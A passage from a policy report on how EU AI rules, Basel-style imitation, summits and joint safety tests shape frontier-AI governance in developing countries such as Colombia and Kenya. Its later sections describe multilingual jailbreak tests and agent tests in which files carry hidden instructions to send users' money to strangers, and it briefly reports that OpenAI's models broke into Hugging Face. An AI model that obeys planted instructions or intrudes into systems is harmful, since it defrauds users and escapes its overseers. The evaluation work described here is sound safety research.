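How far they do depends on the safeguard. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists examples from the Code, including filtering the training data, changing the model's behaviour, giving users access in stages, and offering tools to other companies that deploy the model. Only the first two are clearly part of the model, so Iradukunda's "throughout" is too strong. The table sorts these measures, along with two other duties, by how easily a company could confine them to the EU.

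| Measure | Where it takes effect | Could a company limit it to the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering dangerous material out of the training data | In the model | Only by training a second model |
| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | In the model | Yes, but it would have to run two versions |
| Protecting the model from theft | Wherever copies are stored | Hardly, since a thief needs only one copy |
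| Giving users access in stages | In accounts and contracts | Yes, easily |
| Safety tools for companies that deploy the model | In separate software | Yes |
| Reports on the model's risks | In documents for the AI Office | Yes, easily |

Suppose a developer has $2 billion a year in sales outside the EU, and a safeguard makes its model slightly less useful, reducing those sales by 1 percent, or $20 million a year. If the safeguard is filtered training data, an unfiltered version might require a second training run costing $500 million, so the company would sell the filtered model everywhere. If the safeguard is a separate program that blocks dangerous answers, switching it off outside the EU might cost $1 million a year, and the company could gain a net $19 million a year by doing so.

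The company might still leave the program running in Brazil, because a catastrophe there would damage its reputation in Europe too, and its staff might object to selling a less safe product to poorer countries. The safeguard would then reach Brazil because of the company's own interests or values, and only partly because of European law.

### Whether the Code changes the model at all

A safeguard built into a model reaches other countries only if the developer is required to include it. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), companies that sign the Code must decide, before deploying a model, whether the systemic risks they have identified are acceptable. If not, they must reduce the risks to an acceptable level before going any further.

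If a company judges its model's risks acceptable, it can write a report for the AI Office and release the model unchanged. In that case Christoph's description is accurate, and the European rules have added only paperwork. If the company finds that the model can help someone design a pathogen and retrains it, people in Lagos and Lima also get the safer version. The global benefit therefore depends on how often the Code makes companies change something, and on whether the AI Office challenges assessments that are too generous.

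Crum describes the Act as very procedural. A procedure can spread worldwide while each company still sets its own standard of acceptable risk. Iradukunda suggests that, because the AI Office is short of resources, the companies may end up leading the Code's implementation.

Meta declined to sign the Code, and xAI declined to endorse most of it, which makes it harder to predict which safeguards their models will have.

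### Signs of a global effect so far

Anthropic's text watermark is the clearest example of a change that spread with the product. The EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. The watermark affects the model's choice of words in a way the company says people cannot notice. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) reports that Anthropic built it into its models for users worldwide and explicitly linked the decision to the Act.

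Slaughter and May, a law firm, adds that the reason may have been the large amount of computing power needed to run separate models for different regions. That would be consistent with a Brussels effect, because Bradford's fifth condition is that two versions would cost too much. Here, that cost may be why a European rule reached users in every other country.

The watermarking example is limited as evidence about frontier risk, because a watermark helps people recognise AI-generated text but does nothing to prevent a cyberattack. Many users also objected that watermarking could alter what the model writes, and such complaints give companies a reason to look for ways to confine the next European requirement to Europe.

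A Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies found that 47 percent of those that mention the EU AI Act in their governance disclosures have their headquarters outside the EU, according to Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026). *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, adds that more of these companies are in the United States than in any other non-EU country and suggests that the Act could become the global default.

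The 47 percent figure is weaker evidence than it seems. A company may mention a law only to warn investors that it could be fined. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the companies in the sample were based outside the EU. If 80 percent were, for example, companies inside the EU would be about four and a half times as likely to mention the Act as those outside. And most of these companies use AI rather than train frontier models, so their disclosures provide little evidence about what happens at the model layer.

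There are also signs that companies treat the European market separately. The Brussels Times notes that some American companies responded to earlier EU digital rules by redesigning only their European services. Slaughter and May expects the AI Act could lead some providers to delay features or whole products in Europe. If a developer released a powerful new model everywhere except the EU, people in developing countries would get it without the European checks, and the EU's strict rules would protect only Europeans.

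The EU may not remain the strictest regulator. The United States has set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the federal government access to certain frontier models before release, and some company leaders want independent testing to become compulsory. Slaughter and May points out that independent testing could have more force than the EU's rules, which mostly leave testing to the developer. In that case, US policy might shape the safeguards in a model used in Nairobi more than EU law does.

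### What does not travel with the product

A safeguard may reach another country without the information about it. A developer must report a model's risks to the AI Office before putting it on the EU market, but a hospital or ministry in Ghana that uses the same model has no right to see the report. If the model causes harm there, the EU's power to fine the developer gives the Ghanaian government no remedy of its own.

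Christoph (2026) suggests in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* that the AI Office could require every report to include a standard summary of which version of the model was tested, how much access the testers had, what methods and statistics they used, and which hazards they covered. A regulator in another country could then judge whether the tests were good enough without repeating them. If each company uses its own format, every government may design a different template, and developers would have to prepare a separate package for each.

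Christoph thinks this approach suits countries that import AI better than those that hope to build their own. It could also make a modest national law more practical. A developer would have little reason to leave a small market over a duty to hand over documents already written for the EU, since complying would cost it very little. It would be much more likely to leave if it had to run new tests or train a different model for that market.

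The EU still controls the safeguards inside the model. If it weakened the Code, developers could remove a safeguard from a model's next version for everyone, including people in countries that had relied on that safeguard without passing their own law.

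## Imitation for reputation: Basel banking standards and AI bills

Kenya or Chile might draft AI rules that apply to frontier developers because having the same rules as respected states makes a government look competent. Neither outside pressure nor access to the EU market explains why they would. Banking has a long record of such imitation. Since 1988, regulators from the largest financial centres have written international standards, mainly for their own big banks. Regulators in most other countries have adopted at least some of them, although no treaty obliges them to.

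### What the Basel standards require

A bank lends mostly other people's money. Its capital is the money that belongs to its shareholders, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. In 1988, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of regulators, agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8 percent of their assets, with each asset weighted by its risk.

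Suppose a bank has lent $100 million to businesses, with a risk weight of 100 percent, and $100 million to home buyers, with a weight of 50 percent. Its risk-weighted assets are $150 million, so it needs $12 million of capital.

The second version, Basel II, followed in 2004. It kept the 8 percent requirement but changed how banks arrive at the weights. Under the simpler options, the weights come from the regulator or from credit rating agencies. Under the more advanced ones, a bank estimates the risks with its own models. If the bank's model cuts the weight on its business loans to 60 percent, its risk-weighted assets fall to $110 million and the capital it needs falls to $8.8 million, although its loans are the same. A regulator therefore needs staff who can tell whether a model measures risk accurately or just lowers the bank's capital requirement. In some cases Basel II cut the largest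 banks' required capital by nearly 30 percent.

Basel III, which followed the 2008 financial crisis, requires banks to hold more and better-quality capital, enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress, and extra reserves when lending grows too fast. The first Basel standard was 30 pages long, the second more than 300 and the third more than 600.

### Which parts other countries adopted

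In *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards*, Jones and Zeitz (2017) used surveys of regulators in 100 jurisdictions outside the Basel Committee. They divided Basel II into ten components and Basel III into eight, and recorded which ones each regulator reported adopting between 2004 and 2015.

By 2015, 71 of the 100 had adopted at least one of Basel II's ten components, but the average was only about 3.5. For Basel III, 41 had adopted at least one of eight components, and the average was 1.3. The table shows how much adoption varied between the main rules.

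| Rule | What it does | Jurisdictions, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit risk (Basel II) | Requires capital against borrowers who do not repay | 59 |
| Operational risk (Basel II) | Requires capital against fraud, errors and failed systems | 57 |
| Market risk (Basel II) | Requires capital against falling market prices | 38 |
| Banks' own models (Basel II) | Lets banks estimate at least one of these risks themselves | 19 |
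| New definition of capital (Basel III) | Tightens what counts as capital | 34 |
| Liquidity coverage (Basel III) | Requires easily sold assets for 30 days of stress | 21 |
| Countercyclical buffer (Basel III) | Adds capital when lending grows too fast | 16 |
| Globally important banks (Basel III) | Adds capital for the largest international banks | 1 |

Saying that 71 of these jurisdictions were implementing Basel II would be true but quite misleading, and a list of countries with "EU-style AI laws" can mislead in the same way. Even the low averages may be too high, because the surveys were voluntary and regulators with something to report were probably more likely to answer. The figures also cover only rules on paper, and Jones and Zeitz draw no conclusions about whether banks followed them.

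### Why adopt rules written for someone else's banks

The new capital rules can't have made banks in many of these countries much safer. Banks in developing countries often hold more capital than Basel requires, because their business is volatile or their own regulators are stricter. More than a third of African regulators required more capital than either Basel II or Basel III. In a 2011 World Bank survey of regulators outside the Committee, only 15 percent said that Basel II had significantly affected how much capital their banks held. In *Basel Standards and Developing Countries*, Beck, Dafe and colleagues (2018) call the later standards an imperfect match for the banking systems of many poorer countries.

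Reputation is one explanation for why countries adopt international banking standards. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020) gives the example of Iran, whose central bank governor adopted international standards to reassure foreign lenders that Iranian banks were soundly regulated. An executive director of India's central bank warned in 2015 that departing from global standards would hurt the country "both by way of reputation and also in actual practice". According to a policy brief from the Global Solutions Initiative, regulators in developing countries also adopt the standards to stay on good terms with institutions like the International Monetary Fund.

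*The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries*, a 2020 volume edited by Jones, examines eleven countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America. It concludes that financial globalisation gives developing countries strong reputational and competitive incentives to converge on international standards, and that these incentives operate through relations between regulators, politicians and banks.

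A foreign bank that already meets the Basel rules at home also gains an advantage if its host country imposes them on local rivals. Banks that want to expand abroad may favour adoption too, because regulators following the Basel framework are meant to check whether a foreign bank's home supervision is adequate. This helped persuade Taiwan and South Korea to adopt the first Basel standard in the 1990s. Such competition for market access often accompanies the pursuit of reputation and is hard to separate from it.

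Regulators' contacts with one another also encourage them to adopt Basel standards. Two regulators who supervise the same bank in different countries can cooperate more easily if they use the same rules. Many of the African countries that adopted parts of Basel II are close to South Africa, the Basel Committee's only African member. A regulator who followed what others call best practice is also harder to blame for a banking crisis than one who invented a national system.

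Jones and Zeitz found that countries with deeper financial sectors consistently adopted more of the standards. They found weaker evidence that international banks, regulatory quality and a market-oriented approach made a difference. None of these variables measures reputation directly, so the case for reputation depends mostly on country studies and officials' statements.

When nearly all regulators have adopted a standard, adopting it reveals little about a regulator's competence, but reputation can keep the standard spreading because refusing it looks bad. Suppose half of all regulators are competent, and that 90 percent of the competent ones and 80 percent of the others adopt the standard. An investor who learns that a country has adopted it should raise their estimate of the chance that its regulator is competent from 50 percent to only about 53 percent. If the country has not adopted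 it, the estimate should fall to about 33 percent.

### Judging a regulator by its appearance

The political scientist Andrew Walter studied how East Asian governments adopted international financial standards after the region's 1997 financial crisis. He found that mock compliance was most likely where a rule was costly for powerful local firms and outsiders could not easily check whether anyone followed it. Jones and Zeitz cite his finding that family-owned banks in Malaysia and Thailand strongly resisted disclosure rules, which would have revealed how much they lent to related companies. A government in that position can satisfy both foreigners and the banks by publishing the rule but not enforcing it.

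Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, who study why reforms in developing countries fail, describe a related pattern called isomorphic mimicry. Some harmless snakes have the colours of venomous ones, so predators leave them alone. Similarly, a new agency can copy the statute, departments and job titles of a successful foreign one. Donors and investors cannot easily see whether it does its job, so they judge it by its appearance.

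Isomorphic mimicry can occur even when the agency's staff work hard and in good faith, because their tasks may be beyond them. The three researchers warn that giving a weak institution too much to do too early can make it fail at things it might otherwise have learned to do. A banking regulator with ten specialists could probably enforce simple capital rules well, but if it also tried to supervise the banks' own models, it might do neither properly.

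### Signs of learning in what countries left out

Most of the regulators that Jones and Zeitz studied avoided this mistake, at least on paper. They preferred the simpler rules, and only 19 of the 100 let banks use their own models. That number has not grown since 2010. Jones and Zeitz suggest that it may have stalled because the models were criticized after the financial crisis, which would make this a rare case of countries learning from a policy's failure. The countries able to supervise such models may also have already adopted them by 2010.

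Jones and Zeitz attribute much of the selectivity to the complexity of the standards and to missing institutions, such as local credit rating agencies. Leaving out a rule because nobody could enforce it is sensible, but it differs from learning that the rule fails. In *Regulatory convergence in the financial periphery* (2019), they note that Colombia had adopted six of the ten Basel II components by 2008. That was well above the larger sample's average seven years later, but the number alone does not show whether its regulators had chosen well or simply copied more.

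The rule for globally important banks is the clearest case of deliberate selection. Only Liechtenstein reported adopting it. Almost none of the other jurisdictions was home to a bank that the rule would have covered.

A state without a frontier developer could reason the same way about the EU's systemic-risk tier. But a country that leaves frontier developers to their home regulators is trusting much weaker supervision than one that does the same with global banks. A global bank's home regulator is usually a member of the Basel Committee and has agreed to the standard. Most frontier developers are based in the United States or China, and the United States relies largely on a voluntary accord and Californian law.

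The Basel Committee also made it easier for countries to choose which rules to adopt by offering a simplified way to calculate credit risk, designed for developing countries and close to the 1988 rules. The EU wrote its AI Act for its own market and offers no simplified version for foreign legislatures. A drafter in Nairobi or Bogotá who wants only the parts a small regulator could administer has to work out which parts those are.

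### Who would reward a frontier-risk law

Lenders, rating agencies and foreign regulators have reason to care how a country supervises its banks. It is much less clear whose approval a developing state would gain by regulating frontier models. An investor planning a data centre might prefer fewer rules, and the US government has threatened tariffs over digital regulations it dislikes.

Governments also face little stigma for having no such law, because hardly any have one. Suppose 5 percent of competent governments and 2 percent of the others have passed a frontier-risk law. An observer who learns that a government has no such law should lower the chance that it is competent only from 50 percent to about 49 percent. The same calculation gave 33 percent for a banking standard that most countries had adopted.

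This fits the record so far. A frontier-risk law would cost an adopting state's companies very little, since none of them trains a frontier model. If such a law brought much prestige, several developing states should have one by now. Having an AI law at all seems to bring some prestige, and a government can have one without including the systemic-risk tier.

### Colombia's Bill 025

Colombia's Congress has tried repeatedly to pass a general AI law. According to the September 2026 Revista Raya article *¿Por qué el Congreso de Colombia se niega a regular los usos*, a bill inspired by the EU AI Act lapsed in mid-2025. Its successor, Bill 043, combined more than thirteen initiatives. It lapsed without a vote on 19 June 2026, although President Gustavo Petro had asked Congress to treat it as urgent.

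A month later, members of Congress introduced Bill 025 of 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster gives the date as 21 July and lists three other AI bills that followed in the Senate within about a week. In early August, a lower-house committee had still not appointed the members who would report on Bill 025, according to Universidad Externado de Colombia's *Boletín Informativo LexTIC* (2026).

Arias Rivera (2026), a Colombian lawyer who teaches at the University of the Andes, calls the approach of Colombia's AI bill "regulatory mimicry" in *Colombia is Preparing a Poor Copy of the EU's AI Act*. He supports risk-based regulation and considers the bill's purpose legitimate, but objects that it copies European rules when Colombia lacks the staff, money and market that make them enforceable. He expects the bill to burden local companies and public bodies while doing little to constrain the foreign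 developers of the most powerful systems.

Bill 025 is largely a second attempt at Bill 043. Adolfo Gómez of the law firm Garrigues told Semana (*Más controles o más innovación*, 2026) that it repeats most of the earlier articles, with some changes to principles such as free competition and the use of local knowledge. Both principles were already in Bill 043. The bills' stated aims are nearly identical, and Arias Rivera's description of Articles 5 and 7 matches the text of Bill 043. His criticism can therefore reasonably be tested against Bill 043, though individual articles may have changed.

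Colombia's bill largely copies the EU AI Act. According to a committee report in Gaceta del Congreso (2025), the official record of Congress, the bill's four risk levels adopt the Act's standards. The most restricted uses include subliminal manipulation, social scoring by public authorities and live facial recognition in public places. The high-risk list covers hiring, education, public benefits, policing and the courts, much as the EU's does, but leaves out credit scoring. The same report praises the bill for not copying foreign models unsuited to Colombia.

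Most of the local additions concern other subjects. The bill promotes AI education from primary school onwards and requires employers to plan retraining for workers whose jobs are changed by automation. It also calls for the participation of ethnic peoples and rural communities, and for technological sovereignty.

The Colombian bill does not copy the frontier-risk rules. None of its 25 definitions covers general-purpose models, and it classifies systems by how people use them. Article 5 also gives priority to "known and demonstrable" risks over purely speculative ones. If a regulator asked a developer about loss of control, the developer's lawyers could cite that sentence in objecting.

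Arias Rivera writes that Bill 025 lacks the EU Act's clear reach over foreign providers, but the earlier text, Bill 043, does not support him. Its Article 2 applied very broadly, to anyone involved at any stage of a system's life if the system had legal, economic, social or environmental effects on people in Colombia or used their data. If Bill 025 kept that article, it would cover an American developer on paper. Enforcement would still be difficult, because Colombia's smaller market gives it less leverage over foreign companies than the EU has.

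The bill would probably have placed some of its burden on the wrong people. Article 6 required whoever deploys a high-risk system to assess its impact before use, after substantial changes and at least once a year. The assessment had to cover the quality of the data used and the system's accuracy. A hospital in Medellín that bought a diagnostic tool built on a foreign model might have no access to the training data. Under Article 5, duties were supposed to depend on each party's role and control over the risk. The hospital could cite this, but the article did not require the developer to hand over the information.

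Arias Rivera finds it unclear who would enforce Bill 043 and with what resources. The bill would have made the science ministry the national AI authority and let it issue binding opinions on a system's level of risk, but left it to other agencies to suspend or restrict a system. The experts on the advisory council would have worked without pay. This looks like the overloading that Andrews and his colleagues warn about, especially since the ministry would also have had to run research and training programmes.

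### Whether Colombia was learning

Colombia could not have learned from the results of the EU's high-risk rules, because the EU does not yet apply them. Its legislators may still have learned about local harms. The committee report on Bill 043 mentions several harms, including mass surveillance and algorithmic discrimination. Revista Raya describes a Facebook page that had published 1,146 videos of AI-generated people, with 384.5 million views. Camilo Andrés García, the investigator who exposed the page, thinks much of the regulatory debate ignores how Colombians already use AI.

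Two universities in Bogotá have run a working group on AI regulation since 2023. In a submission to Congress, the Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor (2026) reports twelve sessions with more than 500 participants from government, business, unions and civil society. At the session on Bill 043, 135 people were online at the start and 35 at the end, and nobody had signed up for the group on definitions. The organisers sent Congress proposals on individual articles in March 2026. If Bill 025 repeats most of the old text, those proposals probably had limited effect on it.

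The working group also counted 28 bills dealing with AI in Congress at that time. Introducing a bill takes little effort and shows voters that a politician is acting on AI, even if the bill never reaches a vote. That incentive may explain the number of bills better than either European prestige or new evidence. *Doing Business In... 2025* (2025), from the legal publisher Chambers, says that a Colombian bill of May 2025 drew on a Brazilian bill as well as the EU Act, so some European ideas may have reached Colombia through Brazil.

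Bill 043 would have given the government 24 months to write the detailed rules for each level of risk. If Bill 025 kept that period and passed in June 2027, those rules would be due by June 2029, eighteen months after most of the EU's high-risk rules take effect. Officials could use the time to see which European requirements worked, but the ministry would need people to follow developments in Brussels.

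The bill may not get that far. Abelardo de la Espriella's government has since replaced Petro's, and the lawyer Lorenzo Villegas-Carrasquilla told Semana that he did not expect the new government to support the bill as written. If the bill fails for lack of government support, that will be little evidence of whether the European model suits Colombia.

The Colombian bill is therefore best described as a partial copy with local additions. "Mimicry" fairly describes its risk levels, since the committee presented following European standards as a merit in itself, but the word doesn't fit the treatment of the frontier-risk rules, which the drafters left out.

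### Vietnam, Kenya, Nigeria and Chile

Vietnam's drafters copied the EU's systemic-risk tier in about a month, which left little time for learning about the hazard.

The wish to ease the burden on foreign companies is probably still the best explanation for the tier's removal. These companies may have lobbied against the tier, or officials may have anticipated their objections. The government may also have concluded that Vietnam had no companies the tier would cover, just as most banking regulators concluded that they had no globally important banks. A desire for sovereignty explains why the final law promotes Vietnamese models, but it doesn't explain well why the government dropped duties on foreign ones.

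If the aim was to satisfy foreign companies, the government did learn something, but mainly about what investors would accept.

The motives behind the pending bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria are harder to identify. A legislature that had learned about a severe hazard would probably require a check for it, and none of these bills requires one. Anything their drafters learned was probably about discrimination, fraud and other harms that are already common. These harms are good reasons for an AI law, but they do not make it a response to frontier risk.

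In Kenya, the budget should be the most useful evidence, since the AI bill would create another authority alongside an underfunded data protection regulator. If the AI Commissioner got offices and a website but no engineers, while other regulators were hiring, isomorphic mimicry would be a reasonable explanation. A more favourable reading is that Kenya already had a voluntary code, and its senators may have decided that voluntary rules were not enough. Records of their debates could show whether they had evidence for that.

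Nigeria's bill would require providers to assess risks but not to send the results to any authority. This requirement looks like it was adopted for appearance, because the regulator would learn little from it. However, the drafters may have wanted to spare companies paperwork, or expected the accredited auditors to find any problems. AI may also have received little attention because it is only one subject in a large bill on the digital economy.

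Chile's AI bill does not fit the pattern of the pension reforms, in which the countries with the least expertise copied most closely. Chile has more resources than most of its neighbours, yet its government replaced its own bill with one modelled closely on the EU Act. Officials may have been drawn to the EU's prestige, or they may have thought European lawyers had written a better law. The bill has since stalled, but the change of government may explain this without officials having learned anything.

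### Southeast Asian states as choosers

Liu and colleagues argue that members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) choose and adapt foreign rules, including those from Brussels, more than they passively receive them.

Vietnam's approach supports their argument, since it adopted the EU's risk categories but rejected the systemic-risk tier and added its own plans for national models. Singapore's voluntary testing framework also supports it, since the framework addresses a severe hazard (help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons) without copying the EU's legal duties.

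Adapting a norm does not by itself show that a government has learned about safety. Singapore and Vietnam both made their own choices, but neither can require a frontier developer to test a model before releasing it.

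## What governments learn from summits, joint tests and technical help

A ministry can copy a foreign law in a month, but its officials need evidence to learn about frontier risk. Developers and a few public institutes in rich countries hold most of this evidence. Officials elsewhere see it mainly through summits, international reports, joint model tests and technical help.

### Four summits

The first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, focused on frontier models. Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda were among the 28 countries that signed its declaration alongside the EU. Uribe Terán writes that the signatories committed to identifying AI safety risks and developing policies to deal with them.

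The Seoul summit of May 2024 went further on paper. Ministers from Chile, India, Kenya, Nigeria and other states agreed to help identify thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, such as the risk of it helping someone develop chemical or biological weapons. The EU's systemic-risk tier is based on a similar idea, but the Chilean, Kenyan and Nigerian bills contain no such threshold. The ministers may have learned something in Seoul that never reached the people drafting the bills, or they may have signed because signing required nothing of them.

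The Seoul summit also put more emphasis on inequality between countries, and the Paris summit of February 2025 continued this emphasis. In Paris, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for common standards to address risks. But he also spoke at length about access to computing power, talent and data, and warned against fears of machine superiority.

India hosted the next summit in February 2026, the first in the series held in a developing country, according to the Indian think tank CPPR. The newsletter article *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits. Kenya's Ministry of ICT reports in *India, Italy, and Kenya Partner to Drive Sovereign AI Adoption Across Africa* (2026) that one result for Kenya was a partnership with India and Italy to bring voice-enabled AI to important sectors in Africa. The hazards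 looked less theoretical five months after the summit, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

Developing states gained influence over the summits as the summits moved away from frontier risk, perhaps because many of their governments wanted to discuss access instead. Officials learn from each other at these meetings. Lokmat Times reported that a speaker on Ghana's national AI strategy said at one summit that "a lot have been learned" through a policy network that includes India, but he was talking about how to write a strategy.

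### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific review, the International AI Safety Report, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. About 30 countries, including Brazil, Chile, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, nominated experts to a panel that advises the writers. The report deals with frontier risk more directly than any other channel open to developing states. It covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the evidence on how well safeguards work.

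The review is designed not to recommend particular policies, as Kimaiyo notes in *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* (Kenya's Standard newspaper). A minister can learn about the hazard from the review but has to look elsewhere for a rule, and the EU's text is the easiest to find.

The Standard's headline links the 2026 edition to Kenya's work on AI policy. Kenya's AI bill dates from February 2026, the same month that edition came out, so its drafters can hardly have relied on it, though they could have read the previous edition, published a year earlier. The bill would not require developers to check whether a model could help with weapons or escape human control, two of the review's main subjects.

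Each country's expert on the panel sees the evidence early, but whether anyone in the ministry hears about it depends a good deal on where that expert works.

### Three joint tests

The evaluation network offers more practical experience. Its members are ten governments or their institutes: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member and the only developing state. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025, members meeting in San Diego confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and a mandate centred on how to test AI, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*.

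Its members have published three joint tests:

| Test | What they tested | Languages | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 (pilot) | One open model on three standard sets of questions | 14 in the language part | The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili |
| February 2025 | Two open models' replies to harmful requests, plus a cybersecurity part | 10 | Safeguards slightly weaker outside English |
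| July 2025 | Two models acting as agents, on fraud and data leaks, plus a cybersecurity part | 9 | Low pass rates, no consistent pattern by language |

The language part of the pilot measured ability, not safety. Its main purpose was to find out how institutes could work together. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* explains that members ran the same model on two testing platforms and compared the results.

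### Do safeguards weaken outside English?

The second test provides the best evidence. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated about 700 English prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, though they translated only part of the set into some languages. The prompts concerned privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Singapore's institute ran the prompts on two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Another AI model evaluated the replies, and human annotators then checked the evaluations.

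The annotators found 85 percent of one model's replies acceptable on average, and 74 percent of the other's. Scores in most languages were slightly lower than in English, but all were within about 10 to 15 percent of the English score. The models did worst on jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili at least one model gave an acceptable reply to them only about half the time. In several languages, including Swahili, a model sometimes warned the user and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway.

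On privacy, both models were safer in at least one other language than in English, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on some types of harm. That gap could help a Kenyan ministry choose a chatbot, but the published results do not identify which model was which.

These results are rough because most languages had a single run and few annotators, and some prompts didn't work after translation. For example, Canada's annotators judged the Cantonese replies by Canadian law, under which the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had already expired, so a prompt about infringing it no longer described an offence.

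The third test dealt with agents, which are models that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on 156 tasks in English and each of eight other languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, while others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger. The larger model passed about 46 percent of the time on average and the smaller one 23 percent. The overall pass rate was slightly higher in English, but only because of the larger model.

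The pass rates are low partly because an agent that couldn't use its tools to complete a harmless task could be marked as failing, even if it had done nothing dangerous. This kind of failure occurred in around 30 percent of the harmless tasks in English. Translators had to change the tools' code as well as the prompts, and their mistakes sometimes broke the tools.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found a clearer gap in a smaller experiment. The researchers put 75 harmful requests to a small open model in six languages. It gave no unsafe replies in English and 35 out of 375 (9.3 percent) in Bengali, Hindi, Swahili, Tagalog and Yoruba. With only 75 English requests, the true English rate could be as high as about 4 percent, which would still leave a gap. An AI model labelled the replies, which makes the exact figures less reliable.

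That experiment, including translation, took about two hours on one consumer computer. Many universities in developing countries could do the same, at least with models that anyone can download.

Neither the second nor the third joint test had a separate category for help with biological or chemical weapons, but the findings are relevant to that risk too. Someone who wants such help can ask in whichever language has the weakest safeguards, wherever they live. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), published by the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, cites the Singapore-led testing. The findings have therefore reached people who could act on them, but the citation doesn't show that any company has changed a model as a result.

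### What Kenya gained from the network

In the second test, Kenya's staff judged the Swahili replies and wrote the analysis of them. In the third, they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, with the simulated tools the agents would need, and helped analyse the cybersecurity records. Kenya was one of only two members that contributed new tasks without leading part of the exercise.

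*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) coded the documented role of every member in all three tests and found no record that Kenya had run a model in any of them. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own instruments. The paper calls this "participation without power". In the twelve African evaluation projects it also examined, teams that controlled the design but not the computing resources had at most partial independence. The lack of recorded model runs by Kenya may be why Schwab and colleagues did not count it among the states with a public body that evaluates AI.

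Poverty doesn't fully explain the division of work, because Canada, a rich country, had a role much like Kenya's. The records do not show whether either country chose its role.

Kenya's staff probably learned more about how models fail by marking hundreds of Swahili replies than a delegate learns at a summit. But nothing in the published record suggests that they could have repeated the test on a new model released the following month. According to Adan and colleagues, Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no documented computing resources of its own.

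The third test also compared two AI judges with human annotators. The judges disagreed with the annotators in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually too lenient. A government that relied on them to save money would tend to think the models safer than they are, especially in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili, where the judges did worst. Most speakers of Telugu and Hindi live in India, which does not belong to the network.

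Outsiders who hear that a national institute has tested AI safety in Swahili could also easily overestimate what Kenya's work covers and think no more is needed. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, praise the Swahili agent tests but note that these tests don't address the gaps in content safety and jailbreak protection.

In July 2026 the members completed their first guide to good practice for outside evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes advice on choosing tests, making results comparable and bringing out a model's full abilities. The French institute added a paper on testing with limited resources. Its advice, which is good for a small team in Nairobi, is to work out first what decision a test will inform and to start with quick checks.

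Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, except about sensitive material such as datasets on weapons and cyberattacks. This exception is sensible, since publishing the datasets could help attackers, but it also means that new or small institutes will find it hardest to learn about the risks that frontier-risk provisions are meant to address.

Kenya's AI bill appeared seven months after the third test. Its requirements for risk assessment before release and for accredited auditors could reflect what the institute's staff had learned. But European law contains similar ideas, so the text alone can't show where the requirements came from. Evidence that the staff had advised the senators would be more convincing.

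### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN is the only one of these channels where every African state has a seat. In 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) traces both to an expert advisory body and to the Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted in 2024.

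The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise existing research without telling governments what to do. The Dialogue lets governments and others compare their approaches, and the UN scheduled its first meeting for Geneva in July 2026. Neither body can make binding rules. The panel's work overlaps with the International AI Safety Report, and its main advantage is probably legitimacy, because a government that distrusts a review that began at a British summit may accept one from the UN. But the panel's mandate covers AI's opportunities and social effects as well as its risks, so frontier risk will get only part of its attention. Both bodies are too new to have influenced any of the AI laws and bills discussed so far.

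### Technical help with other aims

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, has probably had more influence on what governments write. All 193 of its members adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021, and it offers governments a readiness assessment to help them apply it. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, note that the Santiago Declaration, from a Latin American and Caribbean summit in October 2023, adopts all ten of UNESCO's principles. The principles include safety and human oversight, but they are based on human rights and dignity and give officials little help in judging whether a model is dangerous.

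The African Union's AI strategy of 2024, which isn't binding either, sorts risks into four groups:

- environmental risks, such as electronic waste, carbon emissions and data centres' use of water;
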